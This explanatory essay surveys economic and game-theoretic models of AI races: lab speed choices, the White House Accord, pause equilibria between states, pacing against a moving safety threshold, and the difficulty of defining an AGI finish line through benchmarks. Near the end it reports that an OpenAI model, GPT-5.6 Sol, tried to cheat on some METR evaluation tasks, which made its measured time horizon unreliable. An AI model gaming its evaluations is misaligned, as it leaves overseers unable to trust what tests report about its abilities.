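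How rivals react when one lab slows down depends on the size of the prize. Each rival's chance of winning rises closer to a half, where a month's lead makes the most difference, which encourages it to speed up. But its expected payoff also rises, so the same gain matters less to it. With three labs, the second effect is stronger only if the prize is more than three times what each lab keeps anyway. In Gan's main example the prize is exactly three times that amount, so a small cut in one lab's research does not change what its rivals do, and only a large cut makes them slow down. A lab that cuts its research to 0.06 per cent makes its rivals better off and itself worse off, whereas in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, commitments can benefit everyone.

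A promise by all three labs would also be hard to keep. If two labs follow the 69-month rule and the third secretly arrives a year early, the third lab's chance of the prize rises from 33 to 55 per cent and its expected payoff rises by about a third, while the risk of a catastrophe rises by only about two percentage points.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes much of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats, and to make sure that the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work,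 an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and a board committee oversees the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards.

None of the four layers concerns speed, so Gan leaves every lab's hurdle at 8.3 per cent a month and the race goes on as before. The accord can still lower the risk if the audits lead the companies to do more safety work. To estimate this effect, Gan raises the share of compute for safety from 5 to 25 per cent at every lab. Racing labs then put the remaining 75 per cent into capability research, up from 50 per cent, and the risk falls from 75 to 54 per cent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk is 4 per cent.

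The labs speed up because the extra safety work reduces what they would gain by waiting. They also speed up if audits make each hour of safety research more productive. If safety knowledge grew a quarter faster and the labs kept their old speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But the labs raise their research from 50 to 61 per cent, so the risk falls only to 66 per cent. Even so, the racing labs end up safer in both examples.

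The AI Futures Project's proposals act on speed directly. One would require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers, on top of the 25 per cent for published safety research, leaving 5 per cent for improving capabilities. The group assumes that the safety research would also help capabilities, by about as much as another 5 per cent. Gan finds a risk of 40 per cent under a common limit of 5 per cent and 52 per cent under a common limit of 10 per cent, with safety still at 5 per cent. These figures probably overstate the risk under the proposal, which includes five times as much safety research.

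It is also unclear how far anyone can enforce the accord. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding". But Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might be able to punish companies that break a public promise. According to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), Jay Clayton, who chairs the administration's new Super Intelligence Force, said in October that its first meeting had set out "a protocol and path" for implementing the accord. On 7 November IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* still described the accord as creating no enforceable federal requirements.

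Strict enforcement might slow the labs somewhat in a way that Gan leaves out. The companies promise to fix the problems that audits find, and a lab might have to hold back a model for a month to fix one. But only that lab would be delayed, so its chance of winning the prize would fall, and the same loss makes labs unwilling to wait. The Cato Institute counts it as an advantage that companies choose their own auditors, but in a race, that freedom would also let a lab look for an auditor that was unlikely to delay it.

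The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Gan points out that this would make the audits compulsory but still let each lab choose its speed. The labs could in principle use the regular meetings to agree on a pace, though competitors that agree to slow down may violate antitrust law.

### Two states that can pause

In Gan's model, labs treat a catastrophe as losing everything they might have earned. A government may consider a catastrophe much worse than that. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states trying to build artificial superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. They argue that a moratorium can be in each state's own interest.

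Each state either pauses or races. A state that pauses takes complete care, so its AI is safe if it wins. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, so if it wins, its AI causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1 the winner takes everything, and at W = 0 the loser gets as much as the winner. If there is a catastrophe, each state loses C, which can be larger than 1.

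If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the size of its lead. Roussel and colleagues call σ technological uncertainty and describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. In their equations, however, somebody always wins, so σ instead measures how weakly a lead affects who wins. It is the inverse of the decisiveness, m, in the contest function that Emery-Xu and colleagues use. Racing against a pausing rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ).

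Suppose the states are level and σ is 0.15, so the boost is 1. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If only one races, its odds rise from even to e to 1 (about 2.72 to 1), which is a 73.1 per cent chance.

Against a rival that pauses, racing therefore adds 23.1 points to a state's chance of winning. Winning is worth W more than losing, so this gain is worth 0.231W. But the state now wins 73.1 per cent of the time with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, an overall risk of 10.97 per cent. A catastrophe turns a payoff of 1 into −C, so the risk costs 0.1097(1 + C). Pausing is at least as good as racing if

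W ≤ 0.47(1 + C)

Against a rival that races, pausing lowers the overall risk of catastrophe from 15 to 10.97 per cent, which is worth 0.0403(1 + C). It also raises the chance that the rival wins safely from 42.5 to 62.1 per cent, which costs 0.196W. Pausing is then at least as good as racing if

W ≤ 0.21(1 + C)

The second condition is harder to meet, because a state that pauses alone gives its rival the boost.

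| Winner's advantage, W | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (winner-take-all) | 1.11 | 3.87 |
| 0.7 | 0.47 | 2.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.43 |
| 0.3 | any | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | any | any |

Suppose a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, so C = 2. If W = 1, each state will pause if it expects the other to pause and race if it expects the other to race, so both pausing and both racing are Nash equilibria. Each state expects a payoff of 0.5 if both pause and about 0.13 if both race. If W falls to 0.5, each state does better by pausing whatever its rival does, so in this example a smaller prize leads both to pause without trust or an agreement.

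Pausing is harder to sustain when leads count for more. At σ = 0.1, a state level with its rival raises its chance of winning to 82 per cent by racing while the rival pauses, and under winner-take-all it will pause alone only if C is at least 8.9. At σ = 0.2, racing raises the chance to 68 per cent, and C needs to be only 2.2.

When one state is well ahead, the two may make different choices. Suppose W = 1, σ = 0.15, and the leader would win 90 per cent of the time if both paused. Racing would add little to the leader's chances, so it pauses at any C, even if its rival races. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 10 to 23 per cent by racing while the leader pauses, so it races if C is below 2.8.

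### What counts as a pause

The result depends on letting C exceed the value of winning. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster at full enmity is no worse than a rival's victory, which corresponds to C = 0 and W = 1. With these values, pausing is never the better choice for two level states. If C has no upper limit, a high enough C always makes pausing the better choice.

That conclusion also relies on an unusual kind of pause. Roussel and colleagues call it a moratorium, but it is closer to slow development with perfect safety, because a state that pauses stays in the contest. If both states pause, one of them still builds a perfectly safe superintelligence, and neither loses anything by waiting. If only one pauses, it still wins 27 per cent of the time, and its win ends the race.

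Suppose instead that a pause stopped a state's programme, so that the state could not win while its rival raced. The risk would then be 15 per cent whether the state paused or raced, because a racing state would win either way. C would cancel out, as in Tan's model, and racing would be better by 0.425W however bad a catastrophe was, so no state would stop alone.

Two states might still agree to stop together. A state that broke the agreement would be certain to win, and its expected value would be 0.85 − 0.15C. If a world without superintelligence is worth 0 to that state, it does better by breaking the agreement unless C is above about 5.7. W doesn't affect this choice, because a state whose rival has stopped cannot lose. A smaller winner's advantage would reduce what a state loses by stopping alone, but a mutual halt would depend on C and on each side's confidence that the other had stopped.

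Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year, and the national AI safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence that concern has spread, but in the model, pausing depends on how C compares with W. A government that comes to believe superintelligence is near may grow more afraid of both an accident and a rival's victory. If W rises from 0.5 to 1, C has to rise from 1.43 to 3.87 before a state that expects its rival to race will pause.

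## What happens if the race has no finish line?

Two 2026 models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have no moment when a firm wins a prize, not even a small one. The two firms earn only flow payoffs until a disaster ends both firms' profits. The firms have to decide how far to go and whether to slow down together.

Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reports that at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. On another panel, Hassabis suggested a "slightly slower pace", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." But Amodei added that an enforceable agreement to slow down would be very hard to get.

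Amodei agreed to a slower pace, but Fudenberg and Koh quote the two answers together, which makes it look as if he had endorsed a pause. The difference matters because one of their models is about stopping permanently and the other is about slowing down.

### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that develop AI at the same fixed speed until each chooses to stop. A firm that stops cannot start again, because it would have to rebuild its teams and infrastructure. It still earns profit from its existing technology, but less if its rival continues. The hazard rate of a disaster depends on the frontier, meaning the more advanced firm's technology, and falls to zero once both firms have stopped. It is as if a disaster happens when the frontier crosses an unknown threshold. If technology at level 5 has not caused a disaster, staying at level 5 is safe.

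Suppose that a firm is level with its rival and expects the rival to stay where it is. Developing a little further would raise all of the firm's future profits by some percentage, but it could also destroy them. If a step raises profits by 5 per cent and has a 3 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the firm takes it. If the chance is 6 per cent, the firm stops. In general, the firm stops when

D log π(t, t) ≤ λ(t)

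The left side is the proportional growth in a firm's profit, π, from its own progress when both firms are at level t, and λ(t) is the hazard rate at that level. The firm's impatience makes no difference, because the gain and the loss apply to the same future profits.

In the first version of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh called this imaginary decision-maker a representative firm with mistaken beliefs. The imaginary firm is too optimistic because a real rival would keep developing and taking its customers. Even so, if each real firm can immediately see when the other stops, the frontier never goes beyond the point where the imaginary firm would stop.

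To see why, suppose firms A and B have both reached that point. If A stops, B faces a rival that really is frozen, so B does best to stop too. A knows this, so it can end the race and the danger by stopping. If A continues, its best case is that B stands still, and even then A would do better to stop.

The frontier also advances at least as far as a monopolist, a firm whose rival has made no progress, would take it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a stronger rival never reduces the proportional gain from a firm's own progress, so the last firm to stop has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist.

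In one of their examples, the firms divide a market. A firm's progress raises the value of the market to it by about 30 per cent per unit of time, and it also wins customers from the rival. When the firms are level, the two effects together make profit grow at a rate of 0.8. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 and rises as 0.2e^(0.4t), so it reaches 0.8 at about t = 3.5. We can calculate the chance of a disaster before the firms stop:

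| Where the frontier stops | Level reached | Chance of a disaster on the way |
|---|---|---|
| The firms choose one stopping date together | 1.0 | 22% |
| The monopolist's stopping point | 1.9 | 44% |
| The frozen-rival stopping point | 3.5 | 78% |

If the firms could choose a stopping date together, they would ignore the customers each hopes to win from the other, because neither wins any if both advance. Without an agreement, they cannot hold to that date, 1.0, because either firm would gain by letting the other stop and then going a little further. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute for examples like this one, both firms go to the frozen-rival point unless the contest for customers is much fiercer. Unlike firms racing for a winner-take-all prize, which have no reason to stop short of it, these firms do stop, but only after taking most of the risk.

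### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Transformer described the executives as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would rather stop together. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes this common description. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, either view can be right, depending on how dangerous the technology is.

Suppose that a firm's profit grows at a rate of α = 0.5 a year from its own development and falls at a rate of β = 0.3 a year when its rival develops. Profits a year away count for about a fifth less than profits now (a discount rate r of 0.25), and the hazard rate is constant while anyone is developing. If each firm either stops now or never stops, its expected payoff, in multiples of its current annual profit, is as follows:

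| | Hazard of 0.3 a year | Hazard of 1 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms stop | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| The firm stops and its rival races | 1.2 | 0.65 |
| The firm races and its rival stops | 20 | 1.3 |
| Both firms race | 2.9 | 0.95 |

At a hazard of 0.3, a firm does better by racing whether its rival races or stops, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At a hazard of 1, a firm does better by doing whatever its rival does, so neither firm gains by breaking a joint stop or by stopping alone. The game changes at a hazard of 0.5, which equals the proportional growth in profit from a firm's own development.

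The remarks at Davos fit both cases, because in each a firm would rather everyone stopped than everyone raced. To tell the cases apart, we would need to know whether a firm that was certain its rivals had stopped would stop too.

### Slow news and low trust

If the danger is high enough for firms to want a joint stop, they still have to find out that it has happened. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that has stopped loses customers and is still exposed to a disaster. If news arrives at a rate below

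rα / (λ − α + β)

there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and a disaster is certain. With the values above and a hazard of 1, this rate is about 0.16 a year, which is an average delay of 6.4 years. That is a long delay. A rival that took that long to notice would do so before a disaster only 14 per cent of the time, but stopping would still be as good as racing, because a joint stop is worth so much more than a race. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to 3.2 years.

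With faster news, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium in this example. But each firm would still rather be the second to stop, so both may keep racing past the point where they would have stopped with perfect information. Fudenberg and Koh show that this overshoot is, on average, at most roughly proportional to the delay.

Doubts about the rival are a bigger obstacle. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be what Fudenberg and Koh call a "crazy type", which never stops, whatever happens. Stopping when a rational rival would stop is then a gamble, and a firm may prefer to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. The table shows the expected payoffs at a hazard of 1 for a firm that thinks its rival has only a 20 per cent chance of being rational.

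| What the firm does | Average delay of 2 years | Average delay of 1 year | Average delay of 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops now, when a rational rival would also stop now | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Waits for proof, when a rational rival would stop now | 1.24 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| Stops first, when a rational rival would stop on hearing of it | 0.81 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| Never stops, when the rival never stops first | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

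With a two-year delay, stopping now is better than waiting for proof, so two rational firms can stop together. They may also race forever, since stopping first is worse than racing. With a one-year delay, waiting for proof is slightly better than stopping now, so stopping together is no longer an equilibrium. Stopping first is still worse than racing, so every equilibrium ends in disaster. With a six-month delay, stopping first is better than racing, so the firms are no longer certain to race forever.

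Better monitoring can therefore make things worse before it makes them better, but only at intermediate levels of trust. With these values, a firm that thinks its rival is less than about 9 per cent likely to be rational will race however short the monitoring delay is. If a firm thinks its rival is 50 per cent likely to be rational and the delay is six months, the chance that two rational firms will race forever is below 4 per cent.

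These levels of trust look low because racing at a hazard of 1 is nearly worthless. At a hazard of 0.6 and a one-year delay, every equilibrium is a race to disaster unless each firm thinks its rival is at least 46 per cent likely to be rational, compared with 21 per cent at a hazard of 1. A rational rival can also behave like a crazy type. A government might refuse to stop because it thinks the danger is small, or because it would accept almost any risk to stay ahead of another country.

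### A threshold that moves

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it whenever they like. The safety threshold rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1 as safety work advances. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard rate that can increase with the frontier's distance from the threshold.

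A firm that keeps its capability on the threshold is pacing. Suppose that α, β and r are the same as before, so that α − β = 0.2, and that g = 0.25, which means that safety work supports new capability a quarter as fast as the firms could build it. If both firms race, each one's profit grows at 0.2 a year. If both pace, it grows at a quarter of that rate, 0.05 a year. A profit flow of 1 that grows at rate m and faces a hazard λ is worth 1/(r + λ − m), so

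joint pacing is worth 1/(0.25 − 0.05) = 5

joint racing at a hazard of 0.20 is worth 1/(0.25 + 0.20 − 0.20) = 4

The two are equal when λ = (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.15 here. The right-hand side is the growth the firms give up by pacing, so pacing yields a higher payoff whenever the hazard λ exceeds it.

Firms may not pace even when pacing would give both a higher payoff. Fudenberg and Koh find three ranges, separated by the cutoff just given and a higher cutoff of (1 − g)α, which is 0.375 in this example.

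| Hazard rate above the threshold | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 5 | Racing; permanent pacing cannot last |
| 0.20 | 4 | 5 | Racing and pacing are both possible |
| 0.40 | 2.2 | 5 | Pacing; racing in every situation is not an equilibrium |

In the middle range, pacing lasts because a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to do the same, leaving it in a joint race worth 4 instead of the 5 it gets from pacing. Racing lasts too. If a firm is level with a rival that always races, slowing down doesn't improve safety, because the rival alone will carry the frontier forward. Only a firm that is ahead can reduce the danger by itself, but it keeps racing because slowing to the speed of the threshold would avoid a hazard of 0.20 and give up 0.375 of its own profit growth. Above the higher cutoff, a leader at the threshold would slow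 down for a while even if it knew that its rival would not.

Faster safety work favours pacing. If g rises to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 0.05 and 0.125, and at a hazard of 0.20 perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium. This result assumes that the full danger appears as soon as the frontier crosses the threshold. If the danger instead grows from zero in proportion to the frontier's distance past the threshold, a race in which safety work almost keeps up carries little danger for a long time, and racing can remain an equilibrium however close g is to 1.

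### Too far ahead to pause

The danger here comes from capabilities that already exist, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* it ends when both firms stop. Firms past the threshold stay at risk during a pause until safety work catches up. This can make pausing a bad choice for firms that wish they had paused earlier.

Suppose the hazard is 0.20 and two level firms are so far above the threshold that safety work needs two years to catch up. Pausing for two years and then pacing is worth about 3.4, while racing is worth 4, so they race. The two choices are equal when the pause is almost exactly one year. This assumes the hazard stays the same however far the firms go. If it kept rising with distance, racing on would be worth less and the firms would accept a longer pause.

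Cooperation between the firms also does not guarantee safety. Fudenberg and Koh show that if r + λ < α, some equilibria in which the firms take turns at risky development pay both of them more than pacing does. Our example meets this condition, since 0.25 + 0.20 < 0.5. Two firms that trusted each other could therefore take more risk. They count only their own lost profits in a disaster, so what is best for them can be much too dangerous for everyone else.

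### Hidden capabilities

A firm can respond to a rival's acceleration only if it finds out about it. AI companies often have more capable models internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay before a firm's progress becomes visible and starts to affect profits and danger.

Suppose two firms have agreed to pace, and one of them secretly races for a year before the other notices. By then it is nine months of full-speed work ahead. Since neither firm can go faster than full speed, the rival can never close the gap if the cheating firm keeps racing. At a hazard of 0.20, cheating and then racing forever has the following value, compared with 5 for pacing:

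| Delay before the rival finds out | Value of cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 |
| 1 year | 4.9 |
| 2 years | 5.8 |

Pacing can last if the delay is at most about 13 and a half months, but this limit is very sensitive to the hazard. Below a hazard of 0.15, pacing cannot last at any delay. At 0.16, the limit is less than three months, and from 0.375 upward pacing can last however long the delay.

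In the second model, shorter delays never make pacing harder, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* they could make a joint stop harder. A firm that stopped for good in *Racing to Ruin* could not undo its mistake if its rival continued, so it had a strong reason to wait for proof. A pacing firm can resume racing as soon as it learns that its rival has cheated. However, the second model leaves out rivals that would race no matter what. A firm pacing against such a rival would lose ground until the delay ended, so the result alone is not a reason to ignore trust.

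The model also leaves out any danger from a system that a company uses only internally. Fudenberg and Koh cite a 2026 report on this risk by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. If hidden models can cause a disaster, secrecy may expose a firm's rival to a danger the rival cannot see, in addition to tempting the firm to cheat.

### The calls to pace the frontier

Fudenberg and Koh wrote *Cooperating against Catastrophe* in response to a series of proposals from inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking Washington to support an international effort to build tools for pacing development. According to Fortune (2026), the statement did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that many of the signers he had talked to did not want a pause. That month, Hassabis proposed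 a US standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch. If it found major risks, the leading laboratories could coordinate a slowdown (Semafor, *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*).

In September, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down in three steps. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* lists them as independent reviewers inside each company, common safety standards in democratic countries, and eventually global agreements. According to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, and Hassabis wrote that the "direction is correct".

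Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for the others. The Tribune's *Direction is correct* quotes Amodei's promise to give outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" to check safety measures, report incidents and assess models during training. Fudenberg and Koh suggest such evaluators could shorten the delay before rivals learn about a firm's internal progress. But they would do so only if they told outsiders how capable the unreleased models are. A report that a company had followed its own safety rules would not show whether it was racing. Publishing all research immediately, as in Gan's model, would go further, because no firm could build a hidden lead.

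In the model, a company that discloses its work reassures its rivals that it is not cheating, which gives them a reason to keep pacing if they already do. But the company can't see its rivals' work any better than before, so it still doesn't know whether to trust them. This is one argument for Amodei's second step, although Hindustan Times notes that it was unclear whether antitrust enforcers would let companies coordinate their pace.

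Some observers suspect that the companies want a slowdown for commercial reasons. Homeland Security News Wire asks in its headline whether this is a safety pause or a "strategic retreat". The model suggests that support for pacing is weak evidence of motive, because at a hazard of 0.20, two firms that cared only about profit would both prefer pacing to racing. A company's willingness to accept monitoring that would expose cheating is better evidence.

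The same article describes the hardest case for either model. It reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, and argues that commercial rivals rarely hold back. If American firms expect Chinese laboratories to race whatever they do, a pause by American firms alone will look like stopping against a crazy type. Fudenberg and Koh think their models may also apply to competition between the two countries. They show in a note that the frozen-rival limit still holds with more than two firms, but only if every firm sees the others stop and knows they are rational.

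### Putting a prize back

A finish line attracts firms because reaching it brings a prize. A safety threshold should instead hold them back, because a firm can reach it without loss but risks everything by going past it. The threshold also moves, so capability too dangerous today can be safe in two years. An unknown disaster point brings a loss too, but nobody learns where it is until the frontier crosses it. A model that treats either one as a finish line gives firms a reason to hurry toward something they should avoid.

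Adding a prize to the pacing example shows how much it matters. Suppose that two firms are pacing on the threshold at a hazard of 0.20, and the first to advance by one more unit of capability will receive a one-time prize. Advancing that far takes one year at full speed and four years at the pace of safety work. If the firms arrive together, each has an even chance of the prize. Apart from the prize, the firms earn the same profits as before.

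Without a prize, pacing is worth 5 and racing is worth 4. If rivals notice a change of speed instantly, a firm that starts to race cannot get ahead, so it has an even chance of the prize. Racing is then better if the prize is worth more than about 7.4 years of current profit, because the firm gets that chance three years sooner. If rivals notice even slightly late, the firm gets a small head start that nobody can erase, and it is certain to win unless a disaster happens first. A prize worth 2.2 years of profit is then enough to end the pacing.

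Without the prize, a small head start brings only a little extra profit, so firms can hold back even if each takes some time to find out what the other is doing. Removing the finish line also makes restraint easier because a firm that slows down keeps its income. In the patent race models of the 1980s, a firm that fell slightly behind might as well quit, but here the laggard still earns from the technology it has and pays nothing to keep developing. It therefore keeps competing, and the leader knows that racing will not drive it out. Both firms also have growing profits to lose, whereas a competitor for a single prize may have nothing else at stake.

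Without a finish line, firms still have several reasons to race. A firm gains customers at its rival's expense, and a lead lasts if both firms develop at full speed. Firms may also race because they expect to face a race anyway. Even with a prize at the finish line, though, a firm's commitment to slow down can sometimes produce restraint, as in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models resemble Richardson's arms race equations in that nobody wins, joint pacing looks like a stable balance, and joint racing looks like a runaway build-up. But the firms hold back because they fear a shared disaster, whereas the restraint in Richardson's equations comes from the cost of maintaining a large stock of arms.

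The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also look ahead, unlike the countries in Richardson's. In Richardson's equations, the constants and starting stocks determine whether arms levels settle or grow without limit. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms with the same profits, danger and starting point can pace or race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

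## Would anyone know that the finish line had been crossed?

Fudenberg and Koh leave the finish line out of their models. The models that include one assume that everybody will know when somebody crosses it. In the step race, both firms can count the steps that remain. In the memoryless race, nobody knows how far away the discovery is, but the race ends the moment somebody makes it. In a real patent race, a patent office uses written rules to decide who has finished. A race to AGI has no such office, so the rivals would have to recognise the line themselves.

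The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody could know when the finish line had been crossed, in AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone*, which they wrote after OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025. The Manhattan Project had an unmistakable goal, because an atomic bomb either explodes or doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor think no level of AI capability has that kind of significance. They also doubt that reaching AGI would change the world quickly, which is a separate question about the prize for winning the race.

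### Three ways to define AGI

There are more than 20 published definitions of AGI and related ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor sort them by whether they depend on a system's impact on the world, its internal workings or its behaviour in tests.

The best-known definition of AGI by its impact is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether a system meets this definition depends on the world as well as on the system. For example, whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether we let it run large experiments on people. No laboratory test could therefore show that a system meets the definition, and by the time businesses had used the system widely enough to find out, the race would be long over.

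The line can also move away as AI approaches it. Suppose AI comes to outperform people at 60 per cent of paid work, measured by value. If competition then cuts the price of that work by 90 per cent, its value will fall from 60 units to 6, while the other work will still be worth 40. AI would then outperform people at only 13 per cent of paid work by value, although it had not got any worse.

A company can partly avoid these problems by testing AI on samples of real work. OpenAI did this in 2025 with GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations. But as Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out, the AI does each task in one go, which is very different from doing a job for months.

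A definition based on internals depends on whether a system understands causes, plans and learns new skills the way people do. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers look for behaviour that might indicate it. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, is the most famous example. Narayanan and Kapoor object that developers always turn out to be able to build a system that passes such a test without the humanlike internals. Definitions based on internals can also be too strict. AI is superhuman at some things and worse than a toddler at others, so it could transform the economy long before it was humanlike in every respect.

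Most definitions of the finish line are based on behaviour, which in practice means scores on benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. For instance, one question on the forecasting site Metaculus defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Such definitions make it clear whether the line has been crossed, but developers can build systems that do well on the tests and are of little use for anything else.

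People may disagree about whether a system is AGI, as they did when o3 came out. The economist Tyler Cowen thought it was, while others saw a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that they were thinking of different kinds of work. People can also disagree about what counts as part of the system. For example, a better version of o3 could beat anyone at chess by downloading a chess program, even if the language model itself played badly.

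Definitions of AGI have also changed over time. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. According to Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

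In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers proposed six levels of AGI, from "No AI" to "Superhuman", instead of a single finish line. They rated ChatGPT as "emerging" AGI but did not specify which tasks to test or how many a system must master to count as general. A race model could treat each level as a separate finish line, but rivals would have the same trouble recognising each one.

### Three measurements from 2026

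OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'* quotes a less cautious announcement by Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who also credited the Nvidia hardware that OpenAI had used to train the model.

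The launch also produced a good test of whether a benchmark can serve as a finish line. In ARC-AGI-3, an AI plays unfamiliar games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports that Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software around a model that controls its tools and what it remembers. The Standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long conversations.

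| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different effort settings. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points when both use maximum effort and 45 when both use high effort. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

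The Standard harness gives every company's model the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Astra falls short of that criterion. With the Provider Adapter, however, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 per cent of the levels. ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

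Suppose the first AI to clear ARC-AGI-3 won the race. With the Standard harness, nobody has won yet. If any harness is allowed, Astra has a rival for first place. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level. The choice of harness therefore affects who finished first as well as whether anyone has finished. ARC Prize is already thinking about its next benchmark, so whoever clears this one will face another. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test, because the G in AGI stands for "general".

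The evaluation organisation METR had a different problem in June with GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. Sol tried to cheat on some tasks. METR (2026) calculated a time horizon of 11.3 hours with those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours with them discarded, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

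If the finish line were a month of human work, or about 170 hours, Sol would be one-fifteenth of the way there, two-fifths of the way or well past it, depending on how its cheating is counted. Even with a rule about cheating, it would be hard to tell whether a model had crossed the line. The 95 per cent confidence interval around the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 hours to 11,400, which is more than five years of full-time work. The Decoder explains that only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. METR did not think that Sol was far ahead of other models, but it based this judgement partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it.

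OpenAI set the third line itself. In autumn 2025 it announced that it aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and that September it reported that it had reached this goal "according to our measurements". The intern is a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition is more specific than most definitions of AGI, but it leaves open how often the system has to succeed.

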